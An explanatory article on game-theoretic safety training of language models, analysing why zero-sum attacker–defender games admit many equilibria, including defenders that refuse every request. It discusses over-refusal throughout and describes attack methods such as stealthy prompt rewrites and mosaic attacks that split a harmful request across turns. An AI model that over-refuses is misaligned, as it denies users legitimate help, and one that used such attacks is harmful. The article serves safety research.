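# Equilibrium selection when safety training is posed as a zero-sum game

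## What does it mean to train a model's safety as a zero-sum game?

Developers train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to decline requests for help with fraud, weapons and other harm before releasing them. One family of methods makes this safety training a contest between models. An attacker writes prompts meant to make a defender fail, the defender answers them, and a judge scores the exchange. When every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, the contest is a zero-sum game, which mathematicians have studied since the 1920s. The central concept in that theory is the equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria with the same score. Users would notice the difference between them in safety training, because the defender may refuse only harmful requests in one equilibrium and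 every request in another.

### Policies, rewards and refusals

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process defines a probability distribution over whole replies, in which each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers in reinforcement learning call $\pi$ a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in every situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the reply is the action.

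In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the judge gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write out the right reply in advance, but the model drifts toward whatever earns reward, intended or not. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) saw this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, when they trained one model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. In their most successful run, over 40% of the questions drew such replies, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the model kept asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

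The usual brake on such drift is a KL penalty. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of a starting model, the reference model, and charges the trained model for moving away from it. Instead of the bare reward $r(x,y)$, the training algorithm then maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply a probability of 0.1 and training has raised it to 0.8. The ratio is 8, its natural logarithm about 2.1, and with $\beta = 0.01$ the charge comes to 0.02, which is light if rewards run from −1 to 1. That value of $\beta$ comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing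 Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, whose system, Self-RedTeam, will serve as the main example here. Their reference model is the model as it stood before training began. The penalty also keeps the text readable: Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that it confines the search to the small part of all possible token sequences that people can read.

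Refusal is the right response to many harmful prompts, but refusing a benign prompt is a mistake called over-refusal. Models can easily make this mistake when a harmless question shares its wording with a dangerous one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 92.4% of benign prompts of this sort. After latent adversarial training, a defence that perturbs a model's internal activations during training and does not involve an attacker model, it produced almost no harmful replies but complied with 0.4% of the benign prompts.

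### The game theory

In game theory, a player is anyone or anything that makes choices and receives a payoff. In a simplified penalty kick, the kicker shoots left or right, the goalkeeper dives left or right at the same moment, and the shot goes in if and only if the keeper dives the wrong way. A goal is worth 1 to the kicker and −1 to the keeper, and a save is worth 0 to both. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

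A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as tossing a coin to pick left or right. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. If the keeper always dives left, the kicker's best response is to shoot right every time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In the penalty game, both players toss fair coins at equilibrium. When one player tosses a fair coin, the other succeeds half the time with any strategy, so neither gains by changing alone. If both players settle on a fixed side, one of them can always do better by switching.

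*Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the value of a zero-sum game as a number that the first player can guarantee to receive at least and the second can guarantee to give up at most. In the example, it is half a goal per kick. A kicker who always shoots to one side can guarantee nothing, since the keeper may dive that way each time, and a keeper who always dives to one side can only guarantee to concede no more than a whole goal. By randomising, the kicker can guarantee at least half a goal and the keeper can guarantee to concede no more than half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies for each side has a value, and that each player has a mixed strategy that secures it. A pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium of such a game exactly when each strategy secures the value on its own.

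In safety training, the attacker's strategy is a probability distribution over prompts. The defender's strategy is a policy that fixes how it would reply to every prompt, including prompts that no attacker ever sends. This fits Raghavan's description of strategies, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, as master plans for an entire game. The number of prompts and replies is very large, but it is finite if their length is limited. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, rely on this finiteness for conversations with a fixed number of turns. They give the defender −1 if a conversation turns out harmful and 0 otherwise, and conclude from the minimax theorem that the game has a value between −1 and 0 and at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

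### One round of play

A round of Self-RedTeam begins with a seed prompt. Liu and colleagues draw these from a public collection, half of them harmful and half benign but similar in form. One of their harmful seeds asks for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart for a program that reads public ones. The attacker receives the seed with an instruction to rewrite it. A harmful seed should come out stealthier with its intent intact, and a benign seed should come out looking suspicious while remaining harmless. The attacker first reasons in a private passage that the defender never sees, then submits the rewritten prompt. (Half of the seeds skip this step and go to the defender as they are, so that it also practises on plain requests.)

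The defender, which also has a private passage, reads the prompt and replies. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard in most of the experiments, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. A fixed formula turns these labels into points. Suppose the attacker has worded the request about public files to resemble a break-in, and the defender refuses. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses points for refusing a benign prompt. The attacker's score on each count is the defender's with the opposite sign.

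After a batch of these rounds, the algorithm updates both roles. It compares each score with the average for the same role, makes the tokens behind above-average results more likely and the others less likely, and subtracts the KL penalty. The updated policies then generate the next batch. If the attacker has found a disguise that works, the defender sees more of it and learns to recognize it, until the disguise stops working and the attacker has to find another. Researchers call this online training, as opposed to training on attacks collected beforehand. Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights for both roles, with different instructions for each, while AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, uses two separate models.

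### The min-max objective

Written out as a sum, the objective of Liu and colleagues is

$$\min_{\pi_A} \, \max_{\pi_D} \; \sum_{x,\,y} \pi_A(x) \, \pi_D(y \mid x) \, r(x, y)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's policy and $\pi_D$ the defender's. The attacker sends the prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_A(x)$, and the defender replies to $x$ with $y$ with probability $\pi_D(y \mid x)$. The judge's reward $r(x, y)$ is between −1 and 1, negative for an unsafe reply and zero or more for a safe one. The sum weights the reward for each possible prompt and reply by the probability of that exchange, so it equals the average reward per round. The defender chooses $\pi_D$ to maximise this average, and the attacker chooses $\pi_A$ to minimise it. As written, the formula has the attacker commit first, but when the game is finite and both sides may randomise, the value is the same if the defender commits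 first.

The game is zero-sum because both players are scored by a single $r$, which one maximizes and the other minimizes. Working systems depart from this to some extent. Self-RedTeam rewards both roles for keeping to the required format and the attacker for preserving the intent of the seed, without deducting either reward from the opponent's score. Paulus and colleagues deliberately avoid a zero-sum reward. On a harmful seed, their defender earns reward for deflection, a safe reply that offers related information, and their attacker earns reward for getting the defender to comply. On a benign seed, the goals swap. The players are still opponents, but a reply of pure gibberish scores badly for both, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. The paper argues that under a zero-sum reward, an attacker could win merely by getting the defender to produce nonsense.

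### Two kinds of reward

The objective depends on what $r$ measures. A safety-only reward penalises harmful replies and gives all safe replies, including refusals, the same score. Another option is to make the reward also depend on whether the defender was useful. The table compares the defender's points under a safety-only reward and under the core of the Self-RedTeam reward, with each of the latter's two components given a size of 1 for illustration.

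| Prompt | Reply | Safety-only reward | Reward that also scores refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply, not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 0 | +2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

In the safety-only column the last two rows are equal, so a defender loses nothing by refusing a benign prompt, or by refusing every prompt. In the other column over-refusal lowers the defender's score by two points, and since the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, this gives the attacker a second way to win. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), a talk on Self-RedTeam by one of its developers, describes the same rule: the defender loses if it produces something harmful or refuses a benign prompt.

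Published systems use both kinds. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train on 5,000 harmful goals and no benign ones. Their judge grades each reply from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The defender's reward falls from 1 to 0 as the grade rises, and the attacker receives one minus the defender's reward. The two rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best responses, so the theory of zero-sum games still applies. The game does not penalise over-refusal. Adding a reward for helpfulness would not have been enough to change this, because the reward would seldom have applied without benign prompts. Liu and colleagues have the attacker rewrite benign seeds because a defender that saw only harmful prompts could do well by refusing them all.

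Scoring refusals does not fully measure helpfulness. A vague or useless answer to a benign prompt earns the same two points in the table as an excellent one, and a safe, informative reply to a harmful prompt earns less than a flat refusal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on the game reward alone yields models that rarely over-refuse but may converse less well, and they suggest adding ordinary supervised training on good answers. In their theoretical analysis, a refusal instead gets exactly zero because it is safe but low in quality, and a better safe reply can get more. La Malfa and colleagues score safety and helpfulness separately, with the safety payoff inside the zero-sum game and a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness on benign requests outside it.

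### From automated red-teaming to joint training

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. For language models, people at first did this largely by hand. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues automated it with three models. One wrote test questions, the target chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Even without training the attacking model, they got 18,444 offensive replies from half a million questions. The target stayed fixed, but in their discussion they suggested training the attacker and the target jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images or other data and a second learns to tell them from real examples.

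Developers mostly continued to work in turns, collecting attacks on a finished model, retraining it and starting over. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues released the first version of Self-RedTeam, which trained attacker and defender simultaneously throughout the run and used the zero-sum game as its theoretical basis. AdvGame followed in December 2025 and the system of Wang and colleagues in January 2026. In February 2026, *MAGIC* recast the contest as a sequential game in which the defender moves after seeing the attacker's prompt. By July 2026, a frontier laboratory had also adopted joint training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that OpenAI had trained an attacker together with a population of defenders and used that attacker in training GPT-5.6. The rewards were typically asymmetric, so the game was not strictly zero-sum.

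### What the equilibrium leaves open

The zero-sum formulation is appealing because of a theorem by Liu and colleagues, which states that the defender at any Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain from changing strategy alone. This condition does not depend on a starting point, a learning algorithm or a number of training steps, so the theorem does not predict whether training will reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues describe it as "not a guarantee of convergence". *DACE* (2026), which builds on the sequential game of *MAGIC*, reports that during training the attacker collapses onto a few high-reward attacks and the defender forgets how to handle earlier ones.

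Better optimisation might fix those failures, but it would not by itself determine which equilibrium training reaches when there are several. The minimax theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, and the safety theorem shows that its defender is safe, but neither identifies which equilibrium training will reach. Under a safety-only reward, a defender that answers benign prompts can earn exactly the same score as one that refuses them.

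## Why are there many equilibria, and why is always refusing one of them?

The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues relies on comparing the defender with one that refuses every prompt. Refusing is always possible and always safe, so a defender at equilibrium cannot score less than it would by refusing. In many safety games it cannot score more either, because the attacker can use only prompts on which no reply scores higher than a refusal. An always-refuse defender then scores the same as a useful one, and each is part of an equilibrium.

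### The safety theorem and its proof

The theorem is about rewards in which an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores zero or more, and a refusal scores zero. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the average reward per round when the attacker plays $\pi_A$ and the defender plays $\pi_D$. If $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then according to the theorem every prompt $x$ satisfies

$$r(x, \pi_D^*(x)) \ge 0$$

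where $\pi_D^*(x)$ is the defender's reply to $x$. This includes off-path prompts, which the attacker never sends at the equilibrium in question.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$, perhaps a request for malware disguised as a homework exercise. An attacker that sent $x_0$ in every round would push the average reward down to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well against this defender as any other attacker could, so the average at equilibrium must also be −1. The defender, however, could switch to refusing everything, which would score zero against any attacker. Since it would gain by switching, the pair is not an equilibrium. With $\pi_A^0$ for the attacker that always sends $x_0$ and $\pi_D^{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the always-refuse defender, the contradiction reads

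$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \le V(\pi_A^0, \pi_D^*) = -1 < 0 \le V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The proof's key assumption is that a refusal never scores below zero. Liu and colleagues assume that it scores exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than the proof needs.

The proof also requires that always refusing be among the defender's available strategies. To apply the theorem to their actual training procedure, Liu and colleagues reinterpret the procedure's extra rewards, for format and seed intent, as constraints on the policies each player may use. They write that the guarantee then applies "verbatim". But one of their example constraints is that the defender must not refuse benign queries, which rules out always refusing, so the last step of the proof needs a different fallback strategy. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones would work if the constraints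 allow one that is safe on every prompt.

### Defenders that randomise

The proof treats the defender as if it had one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually draw their replies at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. For such a defender, the attacker's prospects at a prompt depend on the expected score there:

$$u(x) = \sum_y \pi_D(y \mid x) \, r(x,y)$$

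The proof still works with $u(x_0)$ in place of −1. If $u(x_0)$ were negative, the attacker could send $x_0$ every time, the average at equilibrium would be below zero, and the defender would do better by refusing. So at equilibrium, $u(x)$ is at least zero for every prompt. Some replies can still be unsafe, because good replies to the same prompt can offset them. A footnote in *MAGIC* also notes that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation.

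The room that this leaves for harm is easy to calculate. Suppose that the best safe reply to a prompt scores $m$, and that the defender gives a harmful reply with probability $q$ and the best safe reply otherwise. Its expected score is $(1-q)m - q$, which is at least zero exactly when

$$q \le \frac{m}{1+m}$$

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take, and a careful answer scores 0.5 while a dangerous one scores −1. The defender could give the dangerous answer one time in three and still average zero. If the careful answer scored 1, the highest possible reward, the limit would rise to one time in two. Where no reply beats a refusal, $m$ is zero and the defender may not give any harmful replies.

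A defender that gives the dangerous answer a third of the time can be part of an equilibrium if there is some other prompt on which no reply scores above zero. The attacker can keep using that prompt, which keeps the defender's score at zero. It would gain nothing by switching to the painkiller question, because the defender's average score there is also zero.

The usual tests could easily miss such a defender. Liu and colleagues train with replies sampled at temperature 1, where the model draws each token with the probability it has computed, but they run their safety benchmarks at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. A harmful reply with a probability of one third might never appear at temperature 0.

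The gap closes under a safety-only reward. All safe replies then score the same as a refusal, so $m$ is zero at every prompt and an equilibrium defender never gives a harmful reply to any prompt. *MAGIC* also closes the gap, but by using a stricter definition of equilibrium that requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

### The two-prompt game

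A game with two prompts, one harmful and one benign, is small enough to solve completely. The defender can answer or refuse each prompt. Refusing scores 0 on either prompt, while answering scores −1 on the harmful prompt and +0.5 on the benign one. The attacker chooses which prompt to send and receives the negative of the defender's score. The reward covers usefulness as well as safety, because answering the benign prompt scores higher than refusing it.

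| Defender | Score if the attacker sends the harmful prompt | Score if the attacker sends the benign prompt | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both (always-refuse) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses the harmful prompt, answers the benign one (discriminating) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Answers both | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Answers the harmful prompt, refuses the benign one | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Two of the four defenders guarantee a score of 0. No defender can guarantee more, because none can score above 0 against an attacker that always sends the harmful prompt. The value of the game is therefore 0.

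To find all the equilibria, let $a$ be the probability that the attacker sends the benign prompt, $p$ the probability that the defender answers the harmful prompt, and $b$ the probability that it answers the benign one. The average score is

$$V = -(1-a)\,p + 0.5\,a\,b$$

At an equilibrium, each side's strategy must guarantee the game's value of 0, whatever the other side does. The attacker must hold every defender to 0, including the discriminating one, which earns $0.5a$, so $a$ must be 0 and the attacker sends only the harmful prompt. The defender must earn at least 0 against this attacker, so $p$ must be 0. Neither condition limits $b$, because $b$ appears in the formula only when multiplied by $a$. Every value of $b$ from 0 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium, with the always-refuse defender at one end, the discriminating defender at the other, and defenders that answer the benign prompt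 some of the time in between.

The two defenders' average rewards differ when the prompts come from someone other than the equilibrium attacker. If nine in ten prompts from real users are benign, the discriminating defender averages 0.45 under the same reward, and the always-refuse defender averages 0. The equilibrium condition doesn't constrain this average, because it only requires each player's strategy to be optimal against the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

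A reward for useful answers does not break the tie, because it matters only if the benign prompt comes up, and the attacker has no reason to send a prompt on which it cannot win. Lowering the reward for the benign answer from 0.5 to 0 makes the game safety-only and the tie harder to break. The attacker can then send the benign prompt as often as it likes at equilibrium, and the defender is still indifferent between answering and refusing.

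### Why equilibrium strategies are interchangeable

In the two-prompt game, the same attacker strategy goes with every equilibrium defender. This follows from a general property of zero-sum games, which game theorists call interchangeability. If $(A_1, D_1)$ and $(A_2, D_2)$ are both equilibria, then so are the crossed pairs $(A_1, D_2)$ and $(A_2, D_1)$, and all four have the same score. The proof takes one line:

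$$V(A_1, D_1) \ge V(A_1, D_2) \ge V(A_2, D_2) \ge V(A_2, D_1) \ge V(A_1, D_1)$$

The first step holds because $D_1$ is the defender's best response to $A_1$. The second holds because $A_2$ is the attacker's best response to $D_2$, and so makes the score as low as possible. The third and fourth steps follow from the same argument with the pairs exchanged. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Therefore $D_2$ is also a best response to $A_1$, and $A_1$ is a best response to $D_2$, which makes $(A_1, D_2)$ an equilibrium too.

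Von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games described a separate set of good strategies for each player. John Nash observed in *Equilibrium points in n person games* (1950) that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game, which need not be true in other games. Each equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game also secures its player's best guaranteed payoff. *Strictly Competitive Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, extends this rule to a somewhat wider class of games.

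Equilibrium strategies are always interchangeable in a zero-sum game, but they may not be in other games. For example, when two cars meet on a narrow road, it is an equilibrium for both drivers to keep left and another for both to keep right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they will collide.

For safety training, this means that an attacker in equilibrium with the discriminating defender is also in equilibrium with the always-refuse defender. Always refusing therefore remains a best response whichever equilibrium attacker it faces. This also makes equilibria easier to find, because we can show that a defender belongs to one by showing that it secures the value of the game, without constructing a special attacker for it.

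### The full set of equilibria

The same reasoning gives all the equilibria of a game with any finite number of prompts and replies. Let $m(x)$ be the highest score that any reply to prompt $x$ can earn. Assume that a refusal scores 0 on every prompt and that $m(x) = 0$ for at least one prompt, so no reply to that prompt beats a refusal. A defender that always refuses is guaranteed a score of 0, and an attacker that uses only prompts with $m(x) = 0$ prevents any defender from scoring above 0, so the value of the game is again 0.

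Against an attacker $\pi_A$, the best possible defender earns

$$\sum_x \pi_A(x)\, m(x)$$

No term in this sum is negative, so it equals 0 only if the attacker never sends a prompt with a positive $m(x)$. A defender guarantees itself at least 0 exactly when its expected score $u(x)$ is at least 0 at every prompt, since otherwise the attacker could send a prompt where it is negative. The equilibria are therefore all the pairs in which the attacker sends only prompts whose best score is 0 and the defender's expected score is at least 0 at every prompt.

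This set is very large. On the prompts that the attacker may send, the defender can give only replies that score 0. On every other prompt, it can reply in any way that gives an average score between 0 and $m(x)$. If there are just 20 benign prompts, and the defender either always answers or always refuses each one, there are $2^{20}$ possible defenders, more than a million, and each belongs to an equilibrium. The set also includes defenders that answer benign prompts vaguely or badly, as long as the judge does not score the answers below zero. The defender that gives dangerous advice about painkillers a third of the time is in the set too, and it is worse than one that always refuses.

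The always-refuse equilibrium depends on the assumption that some prompt has no reply better than a refusal. If the defender in the two-prompt game could respond to the harmful prompt with a safe redirection worth 0.2, the game's value would be 0.2, and always refusing would no longer be an equilibrium strategy because it scores 0. There would still be many equilibria, because the defender would need to average only 0.2 on the benign prompt, which it could do by answering 40% of the time and refusing the rest.

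There are many equilibria because the average reward weights each prompt by the probability that the attacker sends it. When that probability is zero, the defender's score is the same however it responds to the prompt. By contrast, the game of Paulus and colleagues has a unique equilibrium, because their defender solves a separate problem for each prompt, whatever the attacker sends, and each problem is strongly concave, so it has only one best solution.

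### The always-refuse and oracle equilibria

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) raised the problem of useless equilibria in Self-RedTeam. They use the safety theorem's reward assumptions, with a refusal worth exactly zero on every prompt, and describe two equilibria. In one, the defender always refuses. In the other, it is an "oracle" that gives the highest-scoring reply to every prompt. They define malicious prompts as those whose best safe reply scores 0. The oracle replies safely to these prompts and gives the most helpful answer to all others, which earns it a positive score. An attacker facing the oracle does best by sending only malicious prompts.

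The always-refuse defender and the oracle earn the same payoff, 0, because two equilibria of a zero-sum game cannot differ in payoff. The paper is therefore wrong to call these equilibria extremal in the defender's payoff, with always refusing as the lower bound and the oracle as the upper bound. They are extremal in the defender's expected score on each off-path prompt, meaning one the attacker never sends. There, the oracle has the highest score that any defender could have, and the always-refuse defender has the lowest that equilibrium permits. In the two-prompt game, these scores are 0.5 and 0. The paper's description of the equilibria elsewhere as "indistinguishable" is more accurate, since rewards earned only on malicious prompts give no information about how the defender would treat a benign one.

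To show that always refusing is an equilibrium, La Malfa and colleagues consider only attackers close to a reference attacker, which concentrates on prompts where safe replies earn nothing. They argue that attacks may adapt in training but should stay close enough to the reference to keep their meaning. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two attackers give to each prompt. They then prove that moving the attacker by a distance $d$ changes the average reward by at most $2d$ for any defender, because rewards lie between −1 and 1.

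Always refusing can stop being a best response even when the attacker is close to the reference attacker. In the two-prompt game, suppose the reference attacker always sends the harmful prompt and another attacker sends the benign one 10% of the time. The distance between them is 0.1, so the lemma allows the defender's best score to rise by up to 0.2. It actually rises from 0 to 0.05, which the defender gets by answering the benign prompt instead of refusing it. La Malfa and colleagues rule out such cases by also requiring that no defender can achieve a positive expected score against the chosen attacker.

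The equilibrium depends on this further requirement, which any attacker that sends only malicious prompts meets, without a neighbourhood or a reference policy. Interchangeability leads to the same conclusion. The attacker in the paper's own oracle equilibrium sends only malicious prompts, and the always-refuse defender secures the value, so the two form an equilibrium. The neighbourhood may still reasonably describe the attackers that training produces, but that doesn't affect whether the equilibrium exists.

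The conclusion of La Malfa and colleagues therefore holds under weaker conditions than they impose, but only for the reward in the theorem. Under the reward with which Liu and colleagues actually train Self-RedTeam, refusals do not score the same on every prompt, and the assumption behind the always-refuse equilibrium no longer holds automatically. (*The Attacker in the Mirror* also criticises the shared weights of Self-RedTeam, a separate issue that concerns how training proceeds.)

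### Conversations with several turns

So far the attacker has sent one prompt per round. *Reflections and Fragments* (October 2026) extends the result to whole conversations. It studies mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless and collects the answers over several turns. The attacker knows the aim of the conversation and sees its full history, while the defender does not know the aim and may see only part of the history.

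The safety game covers only conversations with a malicious aim and has a safety-only payoff of −1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise. The paper assumes what it calls refusal safety, meaning that a conversation is never harmful if the defender refuses at every turn. Proposition 6.1 states that, under this assumption, a defender that always refuses scores 0 against every attacker, the value of the game is 0, and this defender forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker that plays a best response to it.

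Always refusing forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy. The defender can never get more than 0, and always refusing gives it 0 against any attacker, so no other defender strategy can do better. The attacker also gets 0 whatever it does, so every attacker strategy is a best response to always refusing. The defender needs no information to refuse, so this holds whether it sees the whole conversation or only the latest prompt.

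Proposition 6.1 places no restriction on the attacker, whereas in the single-turn game the attacker had to avoid prompts on which the defender could earn a positive score. In the mosaic game the defender can never earn a positive score, so no attacker can give it a reason to stop refusing. By interchangeability, every defender that never lets a harmful conversation through is in equilibrium with every attacker, regardless of how helpful the defender is to people with benign aims. The paper proposes choosing the most helpful of these defenders.

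In some conversations, though, there is no useful equilibrium. Suppose someone asks how to switch off a burglar alarm. The defender should help if the conversation has been about false alarms at home, but if it has been about breaking into a house, the answer may complete the plan. A defender that sees only the latest prompt must answer with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so an attacker can bring about a harmful conversation with probability at least $p$. The defender can therefore secure the value of 0 only by never answering, which makes it useless to the homeowner. *Reflections and Fragments* proves this for any prompt that is harmless to answer in one context and completes an attack in another. Letting the defender see a longer window of recent prompts does not solve the problem in general, because the prompt that reveals the attacker's intent may have come before the window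 begins.

The paper's remedy is a "watchman", a running record of the safety-relevant parts of the conversation that the defender updates at each turn. The defender refuses when the record marks an answer as risky and answers otherwise. This defender never fails and still helps people with benign aims if three conditions hold: the record never confuses a safe history with an unsafe one, the situations that call for help are safe, and one helpful answer suits all the benign histories that share a record. It scores 0 in the safety game, the same as a defender that refuses everything. Better memory can therefore create a useful equilibrium, but training on the safety payoff does not favor it over always refusing.

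## Which refinements of Nash equilibrium rule out always refusing?

Game theorists knew long before anyone trained chatbots that a Nash equilibrium can include poor play. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with a card game called Guess-the-Ace. The first player can either quit at once or offer the second player $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. The first player can only lose by making the offer, so at equilibrium it quits. Since the second player then never gets to guess, any guess is compatible with equilibrium. But if the first player makes the offer by mistake, guessing "not the ace of spades" wins more than $980 on average, compared with less than $20 for guessing "the ace of spades".

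Refusing a benign prompt doesn't lower the defender's score at equilibrium, because the attacker never sends one, but it would lower the score if someone did. An equilibrium refinement is an added condition that rules out such equilibria as unreasonable. The best-known refinements rule out always refusing in the two-prompt game if answering the benign prompt scores more than refusing it, but not under a safety-only reward. They also help little when a harmless user and a harmful one send the same words.

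### Weakly dominated strategies

One strategy weakly dominates another if it scores at least as well against every strategy of the opponent and better against at least one. In the two-prompt game, the discriminating defender scores the same as the always-refuse defender on the harmful prompt and 0.5 more on the benign one, so discriminating weakly dominates always refusing. It also weakly dominates every strategy that refuses the harmful prompt and answers the benign one only some of the time. If we discard all equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies, the only one left is the equilibrium in which the attacker sends the harmful prompt and the defender discriminates.

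Now suppose the benign answer scores 0, as under a safety-only reward. The two defenders then score the same on both prompts, so neither dominates the other. The condition still affects the attacker. Sending the harmful prompt now weakly dominates sending the benign one, because only the harmful prompt can catch a careless defender. But the condition doesn't rule out any safe defender, including the one that always refuses.

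Eliminating dominated strategies can also fail to rule out over-refusal in longer games. In a variant of Guess-the-Ace that Farina describes, the first player may give the second player $1,000 after a wrong guess. Guessing the ace of spades is then no longer dominated, because the first player might give the money only after that guess. The same can happen in a conversation. Suppose that after the defender refuses a benign prompt worth 0.5, the attacker can either stop or send an easier benign prompt worth 1. A sensible attacker stops. But against an attacker that always sends the easier prompt, a defender that refuses first and answers afterwards earns 1, while a defender that answers at once earns 0.5. No strategy therefore dominates refusing first and answering afterwards, even though this turns away a harmless request and helps only if the attacker makes a mistake.

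### Subgame perfection and *MAGIC*

Subgame perfection applies to games where players move in turn. A subgame is the rest of the game from a point at which the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

In the two-prompt game, the defender reads the prompt before it replies, so each prompt starts a subgame in which the defender makes a single choice. After the benign prompt, answering scores 0.5 and refusing scores 0, so a subgame-perfect defender answers. Subgame perfection also rules out refusing the gift, because the attacker would stop after a refusal and the defender does better to take the 0.5. Under a safety-only reward, both replies to the benign prompt score 0, so both are subgame-perfect.

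*MAGIC* adopts this refinement as the goal of safety training. The refinement requires the defender's replies to every possible prompt to have the highest expected score available, and the attacker's prompts to do as well as possible against that defender. The paper defines a safe reply as one that scores at least zero. Its theorem states that if every prompt has a refusal or another fallback that scores at least zero, every reply the defender gives with positive probability is safe.

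The proof treats each prompt separately. Let $M$ be the highest score that any single reply to the prompt can earn. The defender can earn $M$ by always giving a reply that scores $M$, and no mixture of replies can average more, so the defender's average score at equilibrium must be $M$. Sometimes giving a reply that scores less would pull the average below $M$, so every reply the defender gives must score exactly $M$. This score is at least zero because the fallback is available.

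The paper uses this argument only to establish safety, but it also limits over-refusal. A defender whose every reply earns the highest available score can't refuse a benign prompt when an answer scores more. It also can't give dangerous advice about painkillers one time in three, which an ordinary Nash equilibrium allows. These results depend on the reward. If the reward measures only safety, all the safe replies to a benign prompt tie. *MAGIC* assumes "for simplicity" that the equilibrium is unique, and otherwise permits an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, which could pick the refusal every time.

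The training procedure also departs from the definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium. *MAGIC* treats an exact equilibrium of this kind as generally out of reach for large language models and approximates it by training the defender against a frozen attacker, then the attacker against a frozen defender. The defender trains only on prompts that the current attacker writes, so training does not directly enforce best replies to other prompts.

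The reward causes a different problem, because the definition requires a score that depends only on the prompt and the reply, but part of the actual reward depends on the seed prompt the attacker started from. The defender earns points for refusing if the seed was harmful and for complying if it was benign, but it never sees the seed. If the attacker rewrote a harmful seed and a benign one into the same words, the defender could not know which reply would earn points.

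### Equilibria that allow for mistakes

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed testing an equilibrium by supposing that every player may pick the wrong action by accident, as if their hand trembled. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, define this test using a perturbed game, in which each player must choose every action with probability at least $\varepsilon$. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of such games as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

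In the two-prompt game, $a$ is again the probability that the attacker sends the benign prompt, and $p$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the defender answers the harmful and the benign one. With $h$ for the reward for a benign answer, so far 0.5, the defender's average score is

$$V = -(1-a)\,p + h\,a\,b$$

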